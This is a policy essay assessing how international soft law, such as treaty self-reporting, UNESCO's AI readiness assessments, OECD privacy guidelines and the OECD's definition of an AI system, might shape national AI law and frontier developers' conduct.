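The best evidence for self-reporting comes from human rights treaties, under which states regularly report to committees of independent experts. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Creamer and Simmons (2019) assembled data on states' reports to the Committee Against Torture and found that taking part in the process reduced torture and inhumane treatment. Their parallel work on the treaty against discrimination against women had found less discrimination in countries that reported more often. In both cases the benefit built up over repeated rounds of reporting.

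Creamer and Simmons found that states which reported were no better at respecting rights to begin with, and that states with bad records did not systematically avoid reporting. Richer states were more likely to report. These findings answer the simplest form of the objection that good conduct causes reporting and not the reverse. However, a new reforming government might start sending reports and improving its prisons in the same year, for the same reason. Statistical controls can reduce that problem but not quite remove it.

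In the 2020 article, Creamer and Simmons tried to explain the result. They proposed that officials come to share the committees' standards, ministries learn to collect and analyse information, campaigners and journalists use the process at home, and courts draw on the committees' views. They looked for signs that the conditions necessary for these changes were present, but did not test separately whether each change improved conduct.

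One such sign was the quality of the reports. Creamer and Simmons read all the reports, dating from 1977 to 2014, that states had submitted under four treaties, those on civil and political rights, discrimination against women, torture, and children's rights. They scored each report on whether the government admitted shortcomings and explained what it was doing about them, and later reports also on how well they answered the treaty committee's previous criticisms. The early reports admitted little. Later ones were generally more candid, though the improvement was less clear in recent years for children's rights and civil and political rights. Governments also got better at answering the committees' criticisms under all four treaties.

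These scores measure what officials wrote. An official who has been through three rounds of reporting knows what the committee likes to read, and could write a franker report even if conditions in the prisons had not changed. The scores support the idea that governments learn to take reporting seriously, but evidence that their conduct improved has to come from the statistical studies of torture and discrimination.

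Those studies concern governments, which run their own police forces and prisons. Frontier developers are private companies, so a government under pressure would still have to get them to change. The treaty on women's rights is a partial exception because it also covers matters such as equal pay, which depend in large part on what private employers do. This makes the evidence somewhat more relevant to AI companies, although inadequate testing of a model, unlike a wage gap, doesn't show up in national statistics.

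### The conditions UNESCO would have to meet

A treaty committee has 10 to 23 independent experts. It invites a government delegation to Geneva and questions it in two or three sessions of three hours each. The members compare the government's report with reports from campaign groups and other sources, and they can be blunt. One committee's rapporteur on torture told Uruguay that a maximum of two years in prison for abuse of authority was too short. The committee then publishes observations that recommend specific reforms, and at the next round it can ask what the government has done about them.

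The open science round had no comparable examination. UNESCO held a panel at which representatives of China, Côte d'Ivoire and Saudi Arabia described their experience, but a government with something to hide can decline to take part. The consolidated report was to go to the Executive Board and the General Conference, both made up of member states. If UNESCO handles AI in the same way, no independent engineer or lawyer will question delegations about gaps in their rules, such as a testing rule that exempts the largest companies.

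The UN's early experience suggests that this gap matters more than the number of replies. Before human rights treaties had committees, the UN asked governments to report voluntarily on how they were carrying out the Universal Declaration of 1948, which was then soft law. Creamer and Simmons recount that an annual system, begun in 1947, drew so few replies that the UN abandoned it after five years. A second system, begun in 1956, drew replies from 41 states in its first round, half of those asked, and from 67 in its second, more than 80 per cent. It still achieved little, because the Human Rights Commission, a body of governments, gave the reports a perfunctory review amid Cold War speeches. In a third system, from 1965, the reports went to a sub-commission that generally failed to read them. John Humphrey, a Canadian lawyer who reviewed these efforts in the 1960s, blamed governments that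 did not want international enforcement, but still thought reporting was the most practical method available.

The treaty committees were not always effective either. Through most of the 1980s, members from the Soviet bloc kept them from judging individual countries, and the published observations became normal only in the 1990s. By 2000 almost half of the elected members had been government employees. Members are unpaid, and a committee can take more than a year to respond to a report. So a UNESCO expert committee on AI could also achieve little if governments chose its members badly or gave it too few staff.

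Repeated reporting is easier to arrange. States report under the treaties every two to five years, and the AI Recommendation is only five years old, so the cumulative benefit that Creamer and Simmons found has had no time to appear. UNESCO could encourage it by asking the same questions in each round, so that a government that promised a law in 2025 would later have to account for that promise. But even a four-year cycle is slow for this industry, because developers can release and replace several generations of models between reports.

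Domestic publicity depends more on people outside UNESCO. In the torture study, Creamer and Simmons traced the influence of the process to information that reached domestic politics through campaign groups, the press and national legislatures. Since the 1960s, campaign groups have also challenged or supplemented governments' accounts in what are now called shadow reports. Anyone could write one about AI without UNESCO's permission, but they would need to see what the government had claimed, since it is hard to contradict one country's answers from a summary of 77 countries. The method also works best where the press is fairly free and campaigners are active, as in the five Latin American countries whose hearings Creamer and Simmons studied most closely.

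Government reports would not affect a frontier developer unless UNESCO asked about one. It could ask each government whether any company in its territory trains models above a stated size, whether the law requires tests before release, who sees the results, and whether anyone has delayed or restricted a release because of them. A ministry could answer most of these questions in a page, and campaigners could use an admission that the law requires no tests. UNESCO collects information about companies separately, through an initiative that Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* describes as a tool for companies and investors. It also offers governments readiness assessments. UNESCO does not use either to put these questions to governments that have a duty to reply.

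The British and Chinese governments would receive such questions. The United States was a member in 2025, so a first round that year would have included it too. Once the United States has left, UNESCO will have no member government to ask about OpenAI or Anthropic as domestic companies.

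## Readiness assessments and help for governments

Many governments could not answer detailed questions about AI companies even if UNESCO asked. They may have no ministry in charge of AI, no data protection law, or nobody on staff who can read a technical report on a model. UNESCO offers such governments a readiness assessment and then advises them on filling the gaps.

UNESCO argues that governments need capacity before they can regulate. In the foreword to UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), Gabriela Ramos, then an Assistant Director-General, wrote that self-regulation had been the norm for AI and was insufficient, and that the world needed capable governments. Countries start from very different positions, so UNESCO assesses each one before advising it. This is sensible up to a point, since a regulator without engineers can't tell whether a company's safety report is any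 good.

But some tasks need very little capacity. A finance ministry doesn't need rural broadband or more doctoral students to tell other departments not to buy an AI system until they have seen its test results. Laws can also create capacity, because a statute that sets up a regulator usually gives the government a reason to fund and staff it. And a government that doesn't want to regulate could use UNESCO's argument to delay for years.

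### How an assessment works

UNESCO's headquarters and regional offices choose countries, partly in response to government requests. Taking part is voluntary. In each country UNESCO seeks a senior politician's backing and sets up a national team, which ideally includes UNESCO staff, the ministry responsible for AI, other ministries, academics, campaign groups and someone from the private sector. A local consultant or research organisation usually coordinates the work. In India a law firm did this. Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026) reports that more than 600 people were consulted there.

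The team answers a long questionnaire with five parts, which UNESCO calls dimensions.

| Dimension | Examples of what UNESCO asks | Bearing on a foreign developer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Do officials need special approval to buy AI systems? Can regulators or courts request information about a system's inner workings? | Potentially direct |
| Social and cultural | How large is the gender gap in internet use? Are there data for training AI in all the official languages? | Slight |
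| Scientific and educational | How many AI publications and AI-related doctorates are there per head? | Indirect, through people able to test models |
| Economic | What share of job adverts require AI skills? Are AI services mostly home-produced or imported? | Shows dependence on foreign suppliers |
| Technical | How many people have electricity? How many data centres are there? | Slight |

For most of the laws and policies on the list, UNESCO also asks whether anyone has assessed how well they work. This makes it harder for a ministry to take credit for a law that nobody enforces, as it can in an ordinary government report.

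The checks on the answers are uneven. Many of the figures come from public databases, so a ministry has little room to overstate its performance. But the legal answers depend on the judgement of a team that includes officials from the ministry whose policies are under review. Towards the end, the team takes comments on a draft from a wider group at a workshop. UNESCO then publishes the report, and it also arranged for countries to review one another's work at its 2025 forum on AI ethics. A well-informed academic could catch an omission at any of these stages, but nobody outside the process can require a correction.

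The report describes the country's position on each dimension and includes a roadmap, which lists institutions and policies to build or improve. Governments can ask for another assessment later to measure their progress. UNESCO can also send advisers from its AI Ethics Experts without Borders network, which ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024) describes as on-demand support. UNESCO does not rank the countries, which probably makes officials more candid but means campaigners can't use a low ranking to get press coverage.

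### From a finding to a law

Chile was the first country to complete an assessment, so its assessment has had the most time to have an effect. UNESCO worked on it with the government and a consultancy for about a year and published the results in a 57-page report, *Chile* (2023).

One finding was that Chilean ministries were not coordinating clearly on the quality and management of their data, so agencies struggled to share information quickly and securely. In a submission to a UN commission on science and technology, UNESCO (2025) linked this to the lack of any policy on AI and the environment, gaps in officials' knowledge of how to govern technology, and missing information about the effects on children, women and sexual minorities. UNESCO concluded that countries need a common framework for data across all sectors, with ethical safeguards built in.

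UNESCO meant its recommendations to inform an update of Chile's national AI policy and the creation of new institutions. In May 2024 the government published an updated policy and sent Congress a bill to regulate AI. The timing is consistent with UNESCO having influenced both. However, UNESCO had described its work as advice for the policy update, which suggests that the update was already planned. The assessment may have changed the policy's contents, but it probably wasn't why Chile updated it. The EU's AI Act is an obvious alternative source for the bill, since both sort AI systems by level of risk.

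Chile also passed a new data protection law in 2024. A second assessment would record this as progress since 2023, but the government had introduced the bill in 2017, four years before UNESCO adopted the AI Recommendation. A provision that UNESCO recommended and that appears in neither Chile's earlier plans nor European law would be better evidence of UNESCO's influence. A rule on AI's environmental impact would be a good candidate, since UNESCO identified that gap and the EU's law has little on the subject, and the evidence would be stronger if the government also budgeted money for the rule.

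Viet Nam presents the same difficulty. Its Ministry of Science and Technology began an assessment in August 2024, with a team from policy institutes and government agencies. The assessment coincided with the country's most ambitious administrative reform to date, according to a text republished by BIIA, a trade association for business information companies. The National Assembly passed a law on AI in December 2025. Officials who took part in the assessment may well have used what they learned when the law was being drafted, but the government was reorganising itself around innovation and legal reform and would probably have legislated anyway.

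### Who has started, who has finished, and who is missing

In November 2025, UNESCO said that over 70 countries were using the method, and in December it said 80. These totals combine countries that have published a report with countries that have held a launch event. Kazakhstan, for example, only launched its assessment in May 2026, as AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026) reported.

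The number of completed assessments is harder to find. Egypt launched its report in September 2025 with EU funding, according to EU Neighbours South's *EU and Egypt Launch AI Readiness Report* (2025). Bangladesh followed that November and India in February 2026. Bahrain, Cambodia, El Salvador and Viet Nam have also finished, and UNESCO has quoted findings from Indonesia, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa. With Chile, that makes 12, though the true number is probably higher. The UN Development Programme runs a parallel series of assessments, and its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) counts 26 completed and ten more under way.

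Funding helps explain which countries take part. In its 2025 submission, UNESCO listed projects funded by the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, in 15 countries, by Japan in 24 and by the European Commission in 18. If no country is counted twice, these projects cover 57 countries, most of those taking part at the time. Japan's money is for Africa and small island states, and a funder with such aims has no reason to pay for an assessment of the United States.

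There is no sign that the United States, China, the UK or France has done a readiness assessment. In 2023 IT Edge News' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy* named 27 of the participants, and none of the four was among them. It left about half the participants unnamed, so it doesn't prove that the four were absent, but no report on any of them seems to have appeared since. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and Mistral are all based in these four countries. India is the largest AI power known to have completed an assessment, and its companies do not train the most advanced models.

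An assessment of the United States might not reveal much. The G20's *Toolkit for AI Readiness and Capacity Assessment* (2024) already compares major economies on similar measures, including AI laws, hiring and the concentration of talent. Those measures don't cover how OpenAI decides whether a model is safe to release.

### What a government can change at a laboratory abroad

Kenya's assessment found that 17 per cent of people in rural areas were connected to the internet, against 44 per cent in cities, and that most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi. Closing the gap in internet access would greatly improve Kenya's readiness, but it would not change how a laboratory in San Francisco tests its next model. UNESCO says in its introduction to the economic questions that it will look at the number of companies that develop or use AI, but the questions include no such count.

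A more capable government could still influence a foreign developer as a customer. UNESCO wrote its second tool, the *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), mainly for officials who buy AI systems, although companies can use it too. Officials first describe the system and check that AI is a proportionate way to achieve their aim. They must also establish that the system is not for social scoring or mass surveillance. If they can't, they have a documented reason to stop the purchase. They then go through UNESCO's principles, from safety to public awareness, and ask what safeguards exist for each and who might benefit or suffer. They can send the questions to bidders, use the answers to choose a supplier, write requirements into the contract, and return to the assessment once the system is running.

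Suppose a welfare ministry wants a chatbot to answer questions about benefits, and the cheapest bidder has built one on an OpenAI model. The ministry will learn this because UNESCO's form includes a question about whether the system relies on an off-the-shelf model. If the ministry then asks how the model was tested, the bidder can describe the tests of its own chatbot but can only pass on what OpenAI has published about the underlying model. OpenAI is unlikely to provide more for a $200,000 contract, but it might run an extra test if 30 governments insisted on the same one before buying. However, UNESCO only encourages governments to publish their completed assessments, so one ministry may never learn what another asked for or obtained.

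Regulators can put pressure on developers even when the government buys nothing from them. For this purpose, the most useful question in UNESCO's questionnaire is the one about access to a system's inner workings, because a country that answers no has a specific power to add to its law. Whether a foreign company would comply depends on how much it wants to operate there. A small country that threatened to exclude a leading model might lose more than the developer did. It would do better to ask for documents that the developer already has to prepare for a larger market such as the EU. The country would need people who can understand those documents, and an assessment could help it build that capacity.

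UNESCO also works with regulators who have more power. ITU describes a project in which UNESCO studies how EU authorities supervise AI and trains supervisors in particular fields. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, so a better-trained supervisor there could affect a frontier developer more directly than a readiness report on a country where the developer has no office.

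Governments can also find faults that developers have missed. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarises work by the UN's scientific panel on AI, notes that users can get round a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. Native speakers can build tests that show how well a model works in their language. If a university team in Dakar demonstrated a failure in Wolof, the developer would have a specific fault to fix and would be embarrassed if it failed to do so. The team would need skilled people and some computing time, but the work wouldn't require a new law.

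### The precedent of national bioethics committees

UNESCO had already set up a programme to help governments act on its bioethics declaration by creating national ethics committees. The declaration calls for independent committees with members from many disciplines. *Assisting Countries in Establishing National Bioethics Committees* (Ten Have, Dikenou and Feinholz, 2011) includes evaluating research on human beings and advising on ethical problems in clinics among the tasks of ethics committees.

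UNESCO at first had the modest aim of seeing national bioethics committees established in 12 member states, according to its record of a visit to Ghana, *Meeting to discuss the establishment of the National Bioethics Committee* (2007). It made 14 exploratory missions between 2007 and 2009, and nine committees had been set up by November 2011. Each government had to found its own committee, which UNESCO then supported for three years with training in working methods, then in bioethics, then in subjects of local concern. The trainers were volunteers who received only their expenses.

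The programme later grew. An evaluation that UNESCO (2017) commissioned from an outside consultant found that governments had established 19 new committees in 2015, 11 of them in Africa. But the evaluator found it hard to determine how many existed at the end of 2016. Existing committees are harder to count than new ones because a committee may stop meeting without leaving a record.

The evaluator doubted that many committees would last. Members changed so often that people UNESCO had trained in the first year might be gone by the third. Governments in developing countries struggled to pay for the committees, and some ministries fought over which should host one. After three years UNESCO rarely followed up, except in Latin America and the Caribbean, the only region where it had a full-time bioethics specialist. Continued help from a specialist may matter more than the initial course, though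 one region isn't enough to prove it.

UNESCO had little money for such help. It spent $1.3 million on bioethics activities worldwide in 2010–11, not counting staff. After the United States stopped paying its dues, spending fell to $275,000 in 2012–13. By 2017 six people at headquarters ran the merged programme on bioethics and the ethics of science. The evaluator recommended that they explain how their training was supposed to produce results, but the managers replied that they could not afford a consultant to do it.

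AI teams may be even harder to keep together, because technology companies can hire away the people a ministry has trained. Those who stay will also have less power over foreign companies. A drug company normally needs approval from a Ghanaian ethics committee to run a trial in Ghana, but an AI developer can offer a chatbot to Ghanaians over the internet without asking anyone in the country.

### Evidence on whether the help works

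No independent evaluation of the readiness assessments appears to exist. The closest is a review of UNESCO as a whole by MOPAN, a network of donor governments. MOPAN (2025) judged that UNESCO excels at policy advice and is getting better at building capacity, but that its monitoring needs indicators of outcomes. UNESCO can count reports and workshops more easily than it can show what changed afterwards. The Joint Inspection Unit (2026) also found that UNESCO did not yet use the results of evaluations systematically in its planning.

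To test whether the assessments make a difference, UNESCO could compare countries that volunteered early with countries that volunteered later, before the later ones finish. This would be fairer than comparing countries that have done an assessment with countries that have not, which would be misleading because governments tend to volunteer when they already plan to act, as Chile's apparently did. UNESCO could check whether regulators in the early группу gained the power to demand information from AI companies sooner than regulators in the later group, and whether any had used it. With a few dozen countries, only a large effect would show, but even a null result would be useful.

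A shortage of money may test the programme in the next few years. Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* (2025) reports a shared sense of urgency about UNESCO's finances at the board's October 2025 meeting. Outside grants protect the assessments better than the regular budget protected the bioethics programme. But UNESCO mentions support for follow-up under only the third of the McGovern Foundation's three projects.

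## How declarations enter national law and professional practice

A government with the staff and the will to regulate still needs wording for its laws. Few legal drafters write from scratch. Most look for sentences that other governments have already accepted. This is probably soft law's best chance of binding companies, because they have to obey a sentence once a parliament copies it into a statute.

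A court deciding what a broadly worded right requires may use an international principle to fill in the details. A medical council can write such a principle into its code and discipline doctors who break it, and hospitals then have to work with doctors who follow it.

In medical research, a declaration written by doctors became part of drug regulation. In 1964 the World Medical Association, a federation of doctors' organisations, issued its Declaration of Helsinki on research with human subjects, which is unrelated to the Helsinki Final Act. The association could not make drug companies follow the declaration, but drug regulators could. A European Commission directive of 2005 required companies to run clinical trials in accordance with it. For years the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted results from foreign trials run outside its own procedures only if the researchers had followed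 the declaration or a more protective local law. A company that ignored the declaration could have its trial results rejected when it applied to sell the drug.

Regulators decided which version of the declaration to use and whether to keep using it. The directive specified the 1996 version, although the doctors had revised the declaration in 2000. In 2008 the FDA replaced its reference to the declaration with one to good clinical practice, a much more detailed set of procedures for running trials and recording their results.

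### What became of the bioethics declaration

UNESCO adopted its bioethics declaration in 2005, four decades after the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, so a law that resembles UNESCO's declaration may have drawn on the earlier text instead. UNESCO's Global Ethics Observatory, a group of online databases, includes one in which UNESCO matched national laws and guidelines to its declaration's articles. By July 2012 it held 638 matched instruments from 34 countries, of which only 57 postdated 2005. The declaration cannot have influenced the other 581, or 91 per cent, because governments wrote them before it existed.

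The only evidence that the declaration influenced the 57 later instruments is that they came after it. They are also a poor guide to the total number of later instruments, because the 34 countries were fewer than a fifth of UNESCO's members, and a bill that a ministry began drafting in 2006 might not have become law, or reached the database, by 2012. A later count would help, but an outside evaluator UNESCO commissioned in 2017 found that nobody had updated the Observatory for several years, for lack of money.

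When UNESCO carried out an earlier evaluation in 2008–9, the evaluators found national laws that reflected the declaration's principles but too little evidence to attribute those laws to UNESCO. A drafting note or a parliamentary debate in which somebody relied on the declaration to win an argument would have been better evidence, but such records had had only three or four years to accumulate. The 2017 evaluator mostly studied UNESCO's programmes, but reported that many interviewees thought the declaration relevant and broad enough to adapt to various contexts. The interviewees worked with UNESCO, so some favourable opinion was to be expected. A drawback of this breadth is that a ministry can also adapt a principle to fit what it already does.

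The best evidence from outside UNESCO's circle comes from interviews that Adèle Langlois, a scholar of international relations, conducted in Kenya and South Africa in 2005–6. Of the 53 interviewees who had no connection with UNESCO, 30 had come across at least one of its three declarations on genetics and bioethics. Eighteen of those 30 knew them only peripherally, so just 12 of the 53, or 23 per cent, knew them any better than that.

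The interviews took place too early to test the bioethics declaration fairly, which governments adopted only in October 2005. They count more against the 1997 genome declaration, because eight years should have been enough for people who worked on genetics or research ethics to hear of it. The UN General Assembly had endorsed that declaration in 1998, according to *Criminalizing genomic discrimination*, an article on French and Emirati law.

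In a 2008 article, Langlois compared the bioethics declaration with national guidelines and practice in the two countries. She concluded that people have to adapt universal principles to local conditions before they can apply them meaningfully. Her 2013 book, *Negotiating Bioethics*, also drew on fieldwork in France and Britain and covered UNESCO's efforts to get its declarations put into practice. If she is right about adaptation, somebody in each country has to do the hard part of the work after a declaration is adopted.

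Some lawmakers and lawyers cite UNESCO's declaration. Brazil's National Health Council listed it, alongside the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki, in the preamble to Resolution 466 of 2012, which sets binding rules for research on human beings. But the Council had already required informed consent and ethics committee review in a 1996 resolution, so UNESCO can't have been the source of these central rules. A document from an inter-American human rights case, held in the litigation group CEJIL's online collection, cites the declaration's article on ethics committees in a footnote, along with articles from UNESCO's two earlier declarations. Such a footnote shows little more than that lawyers know the declaration exists.

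*The Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Right* (Byk, 2025) describes "a significant gap" between the proclamation of universal principles and reality. Byk is a judge and a vice-president of UNESCO's Intergovernmental Bioethics Committee, and so has more reason than most to defend the declaration's record.

### The OECD's privacy guidelines

Governments borrowed much more visibly from the OECD's privacy guidelines, which were adopted in September 1980 and were also non-binding. Their eight principles for organisations that hold personal data covered limits on collection, data quality, the purpose of collection, later uses, security, openness, people's access to their own records, and accountability.

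Australia's parliament cited the OECD's recommendation in the preamble to its Privacy Act of 1988. New Zealand's parliament went further, describing its 1993 act as one to protect privacy "in general accordance with" the recommendation, and it cited the OECD guidelines again when it replaced that act in 2020. These citations are stronger evidence of influence than Brazil's, because neither country had a comprehensive privacy law beforehand and the new laws closely followed the principles.

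Some privacy laws resemble the OECD's text for reasons other than its influence. Sweden passed a national data protection law in 1973, and the Council of Europe opened a binding data protection treaty in January 1981, so the ideas were already in circulation. From 1995 the EU restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, which gave foreign governments a commercial reason to imitate European law. The case for the OECD's influence is strongest for early laws outside Europe, though even there the influence was partly luck. Michael Kirby, the Australian judge who chaired the OECD's group of experts, also headed the Australian Law Reform Commission at the time, while it was working on proposals for a privacy law.

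The OECD privacy guidelines defined a "data controller", roughly the person or body that decides what happens to personal data, and made that controller accountable for following the other principles. Legislators could therefore turn most of the principles into legal requirements by changing "should" to "must" and adding a regulator. The sentence on "adequate management of risk" in UNESCO's bioethics declaration doesn't make anyone responsible for that management. OECD governments also shared a commercial problem, since companies had begun sending data across borders and incompatible national laws threatened to stop them.

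Australia's 1988 privacy act applied mainly to federal agencies. General privacy rules did not cover private companies until December 2001, 21 years after the OECD adopted its privacy guidelines. At the same pace, rules based on UNESCO's 2021 AI Recommendation would not cover companies until 2042.

### The OECD's definition of an AI system

The OECD's success with AI has been faster and narrower. Legislators have borrowed its definition of an AI system, first published with its AI Principles in 2019 and revised in November 2023. Comparing four versions shows how much of the wording they kept.

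| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | California's SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" | "engineered or machine-based system" |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
| What it does | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same words as OECD 2023 | Almost the same words |
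| Is "content" a listed output? | No | Yes | Yes | No list |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "varies in its level of autonomy" |
| Change after release | Not mentioned | Systems vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Not mentioned |

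Copied phrases are much better evidence of borrowing than similar ideas, because two drafters are unlikely to arrive independently at "infers, from the input it receives". The EU's negotiators took that phrase from the new OECD text, kept the older wording on autonomy, and wrote in a recital that the definition should be "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations. California's legislators used the phrase "engineered or machine-based", which matches earlier wording in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI risk framework of 2023. The institute had adapted that wording from the OECD's text, which it credited.

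Congress used the OECD's 2019 wording in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, so that wording has entered the law of the country where most frontier developers are based. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Garcia, Tursman and colleagues, 2026) traces one lineage of AI definitions to the OECD and another to a US defence authorisation act.

The EU also influenced the OECD. Euractiv reported in November 2023 that the OECD had updated its definition of AI partly to inform the EU's AI Act, which negotiators were then finishing. Many of the same governments sat in both organisations. Even if the OECD had never written a definition, the Act would have regulated AI and the Commission would have needed to define it, but nobody knows what definition the EU would have chosen.

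#### What the definition requires of a developer

The OECD's definition of an AI system imposes no duties by itself. The OECD says the definition is meant to state what counts as an AI system for the purposes of its recommendation. A legislator who copies it settles which products the rest of the law covers, but has to find the duties elsewhere.

The definition's coverage does matter in borderline cases. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to human-defined objectives and did not list content among a system's outputs, so a company might have argued that it fitted a chatbot badly. That argument would fail under the 2023 wording. The OECD explains that even implicit objectives can be traced back to a human who started the system's development, and that some systems can develop implicit sub-objectives of their own. The harder cases now are simple statistical tools, whose makers may want to know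 whether their tools "infer" anything.

No frontier developer is in that position. The more serious question for these developers is whether a law's special rules for the most powerful models apply to them, and the OECD's definition does not settle that. The EU applies such rules to "general-purpose AI models", which it defines separately from AI systems, and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Legislators took none of these thresholds from the OECD or UNESCO.

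Once legislators copy a definition, its authors no longer control it. White & Case, an international law firm, notes that the EU's version is based on the OECD's but not identical to it, and that its wording leaves substantial doubt. The European Commission published guidelines in February 2025 to reduce the doubt, but these are not binding either. CEDPO's *How to define an AI System under the AI Act* points out that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. A developer in a dispute could quote the OECD's explanations to that court, but the court could disregard them.

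Boone (2025), in *The Challenge of Defining AI in the EU AI Act*, argues that the EU needs a definition that only its own legislative process can change. The Commission's 2021 proposal included a list of AI techniques that the Commission could have updated by itself, but legislators removed it. A fixed copy of the OECD's definition gives companies more certainty, but if the OECD improves its definition again, EU law will keep the old one until legislators change it. European drug regulators accepted the same disadvantage with the 1996 Declaration of Helsinki.

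### National strategies in Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana

There is no comparable record of wording copied from UNESCO's AI Recommendation, and its supporters point instead to national AI strategies. The strategies of Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana are said to draw on it. Ghana drafted its strategy in 2022 for the decade from 2023, Nigeria published a draft in August 2024, and Kenya launched its strategy for 2025–2030 in March 2025.

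The dates fit, so officials in all three countries could have used the UNESCO text, but they also had other sources. The OECD AI Principles were older, the African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024, and Germany's development agency supported the work in Ghana and Kenya. Fairness, transparency and human oversight appear in nearly all such documents, so their presence in a strategy does not identify the source. Stronger evidence of UNESCO's influence would be a provision distinctive to its text, such as the rule on testing before release.

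A strategy is also a plan for what the government will do, which may include developing skills, building data centres and passing a future law, but it places no obligations on companies. In Kenya and Ghana, the binding rules on automated decisions are in data protection law. Ghana's 2012 act, Kenya's 2019 act and Nigeria's 2023 act all give people some protection against decisions made by a computer alone, which is close to UNESCO's provision on algorithmic decisions. The Ghanaian and Kenyan acts predate UNESCO's AI Recommendation, and all three resemble European data protection law, so they belong to the line of borrowing that includes the OECD's privacy guidelines.

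Kenya's act has already been enforced against a foreign technology company. Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had scanned Kenyans' irises in return for cryptocurrency. The Katiba Institute, a constitutional rights group in Nairobi, went to court, and in May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete the biometric data, finding that it had not carried out an adequate data protection impact assessment or obtained valid consent. UNESCO also recommends impact assessments, but the Katiba Institute could enforce this one in court because parliament had made it a statutory duty. Worldcoin does not train frontier models, but a developer that processed Kenyans' personal data could face a similar claim under the same act.

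If the strategies affect companies, they will do so through later bills. An amendment that required companies to test AI systems before release and send the results to a named regulator would be good evidence of UNESCO's influence, particularly if it kept some of UNESCO's wording.

### Why drafters borrow technical wording, and when courts use principles

Drafters have practical reasons to prefer precise text. They can copy a definition quickly, but to turn "fairness" into law they must decide who owes it to whom, how to measure it, and what happens to those who fall short, and each decision provokes opposition. Companies that sell in many countries also want the same terms everywhere. White & Case calls defining AI a foundational challenge for international businesses because the definition varies between jurisdictions.

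Precision is only part of the explanation. The OECD's definition is easy to borrow partly because a government that adopts it can still impose heavy duties, light duties or none. Its spread is therefore weak evidence that governments would copy an equally precise rule that restricted companies. Some of the OECD's privacy principles were also quite loose. The one on collection begins by stating only that there should be limits. Legislators used these principles because they made clear whom they applied to and solved a problem that governments already wanted to solve.

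The EU's AI Act bans some forms of social scoring, but the timing suggests that this precise prohibition did not spread from UNESCO's clause against the practice. An expert group advising the Commission called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals in 2019, well before UNESCO's draft contained one, and the Commission proposed a ban in April 2021. If either body influenced the other, the EU probably influenced UNESCO.

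Informed consent is a counterexample, because it is a general principle that judges have made binding. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Case of I.V. v. Bolivia* (2016) concerned a Peruvian refugee whose doctor tied her fallopian tubes during a caesarean section in La Paz in July 2000. The doctor claimed that she had agreed aloud during the operation, while under epidural anaesthesia. Bolivia's health ministry audited the case, found no written consent from before the surgery, and considered consent sought during an operation unacceptable. The criminal case in Bolivia still failed because too much time had passed.

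*Gendered Power Relations and Informed Consent* (Hevia and Constantin, 2018) explains how the court reached its ruling against Bolivia. The court treated the patient's informed consent as a necessary condition of medical treatment because consent protects her autonomy and therefore her dignity. It also drew on an ethical framework from the International Federation of Gynecology and Obstetrics, a professional body, to explain why women are often vulnerable in medical care. The judges could then hold Bolivia responsible under two treaties it had accepted, the American Convention on Human Rights and a convention on violence against women.

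Vague wording was not an obstacle here because other people made it precise. Doctors had worked out over decades what proper consent involves, auditors could check the patient's file against those standards, and a court had the authority to decide what the treaties required. Legal scholars are still working out how the law should treat consent. *Informed consent as a human right* notes that the court has often linked consent to other rights, such as health and personal integrity, and argues that it should be a right of its own.

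AI has few of these supports, and engineers have no settled professional standard for how much testing is enough before release. Hevia and Constantin add that even in medicine, legal change will not achieve its purpose unless professional associations and campaign groups press for it. I.V. also had to wait 16 years after the operation for her ruling. The court that issued it judges states, not companies, and has no jurisdiction over the United States.

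## Review meetings and citizen monitors: the Helsinki Final Act

No court could enforce the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, but within a year Soviet citizens were citing it against their own government. They relied on the text, which the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had signed, and on a series of conferences where other governments could ask about it. His signature was poor evidence of what he meant to do, as acceptance without a vote usually is. The case is therefore mainly a test of what outsiders can do with a promise that its maker does not intend to keep.

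### What the states agreed

The Soviet Union had been proposing a European security agreement since 1954, mainly to secure the borders and governments that the Second World War had left in eastern Europe. Western European governments accepted the idea on condition that the agenda also covered human rights, contacts between people and the flow of information, as Badalassi and Snyder recount in their *Introduction* to a volume on the conference. After two years of negotiations, the leaders of 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975. The signatories included the United States, Canada and almost every country in Europe, though not Albania.

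*Helsinki Summit, Final Act* (1975), from the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), begins with ten principles. States agree to regard one another's frontiers as "inviolable" (the third principle), to refrain from intervening in one another's internal affairs (the sixth), and to respect human rights and confirm that individuals are entitled to know and act on those rights (the seventh). A government could cite the sixth principle to reject questions about its prisons, and its critics could cite the seventh to keep asking them. The negotiators left this conflict unresolved, declaring all ten principles to be of primary significance and asking readers to interpret each in light of the others.

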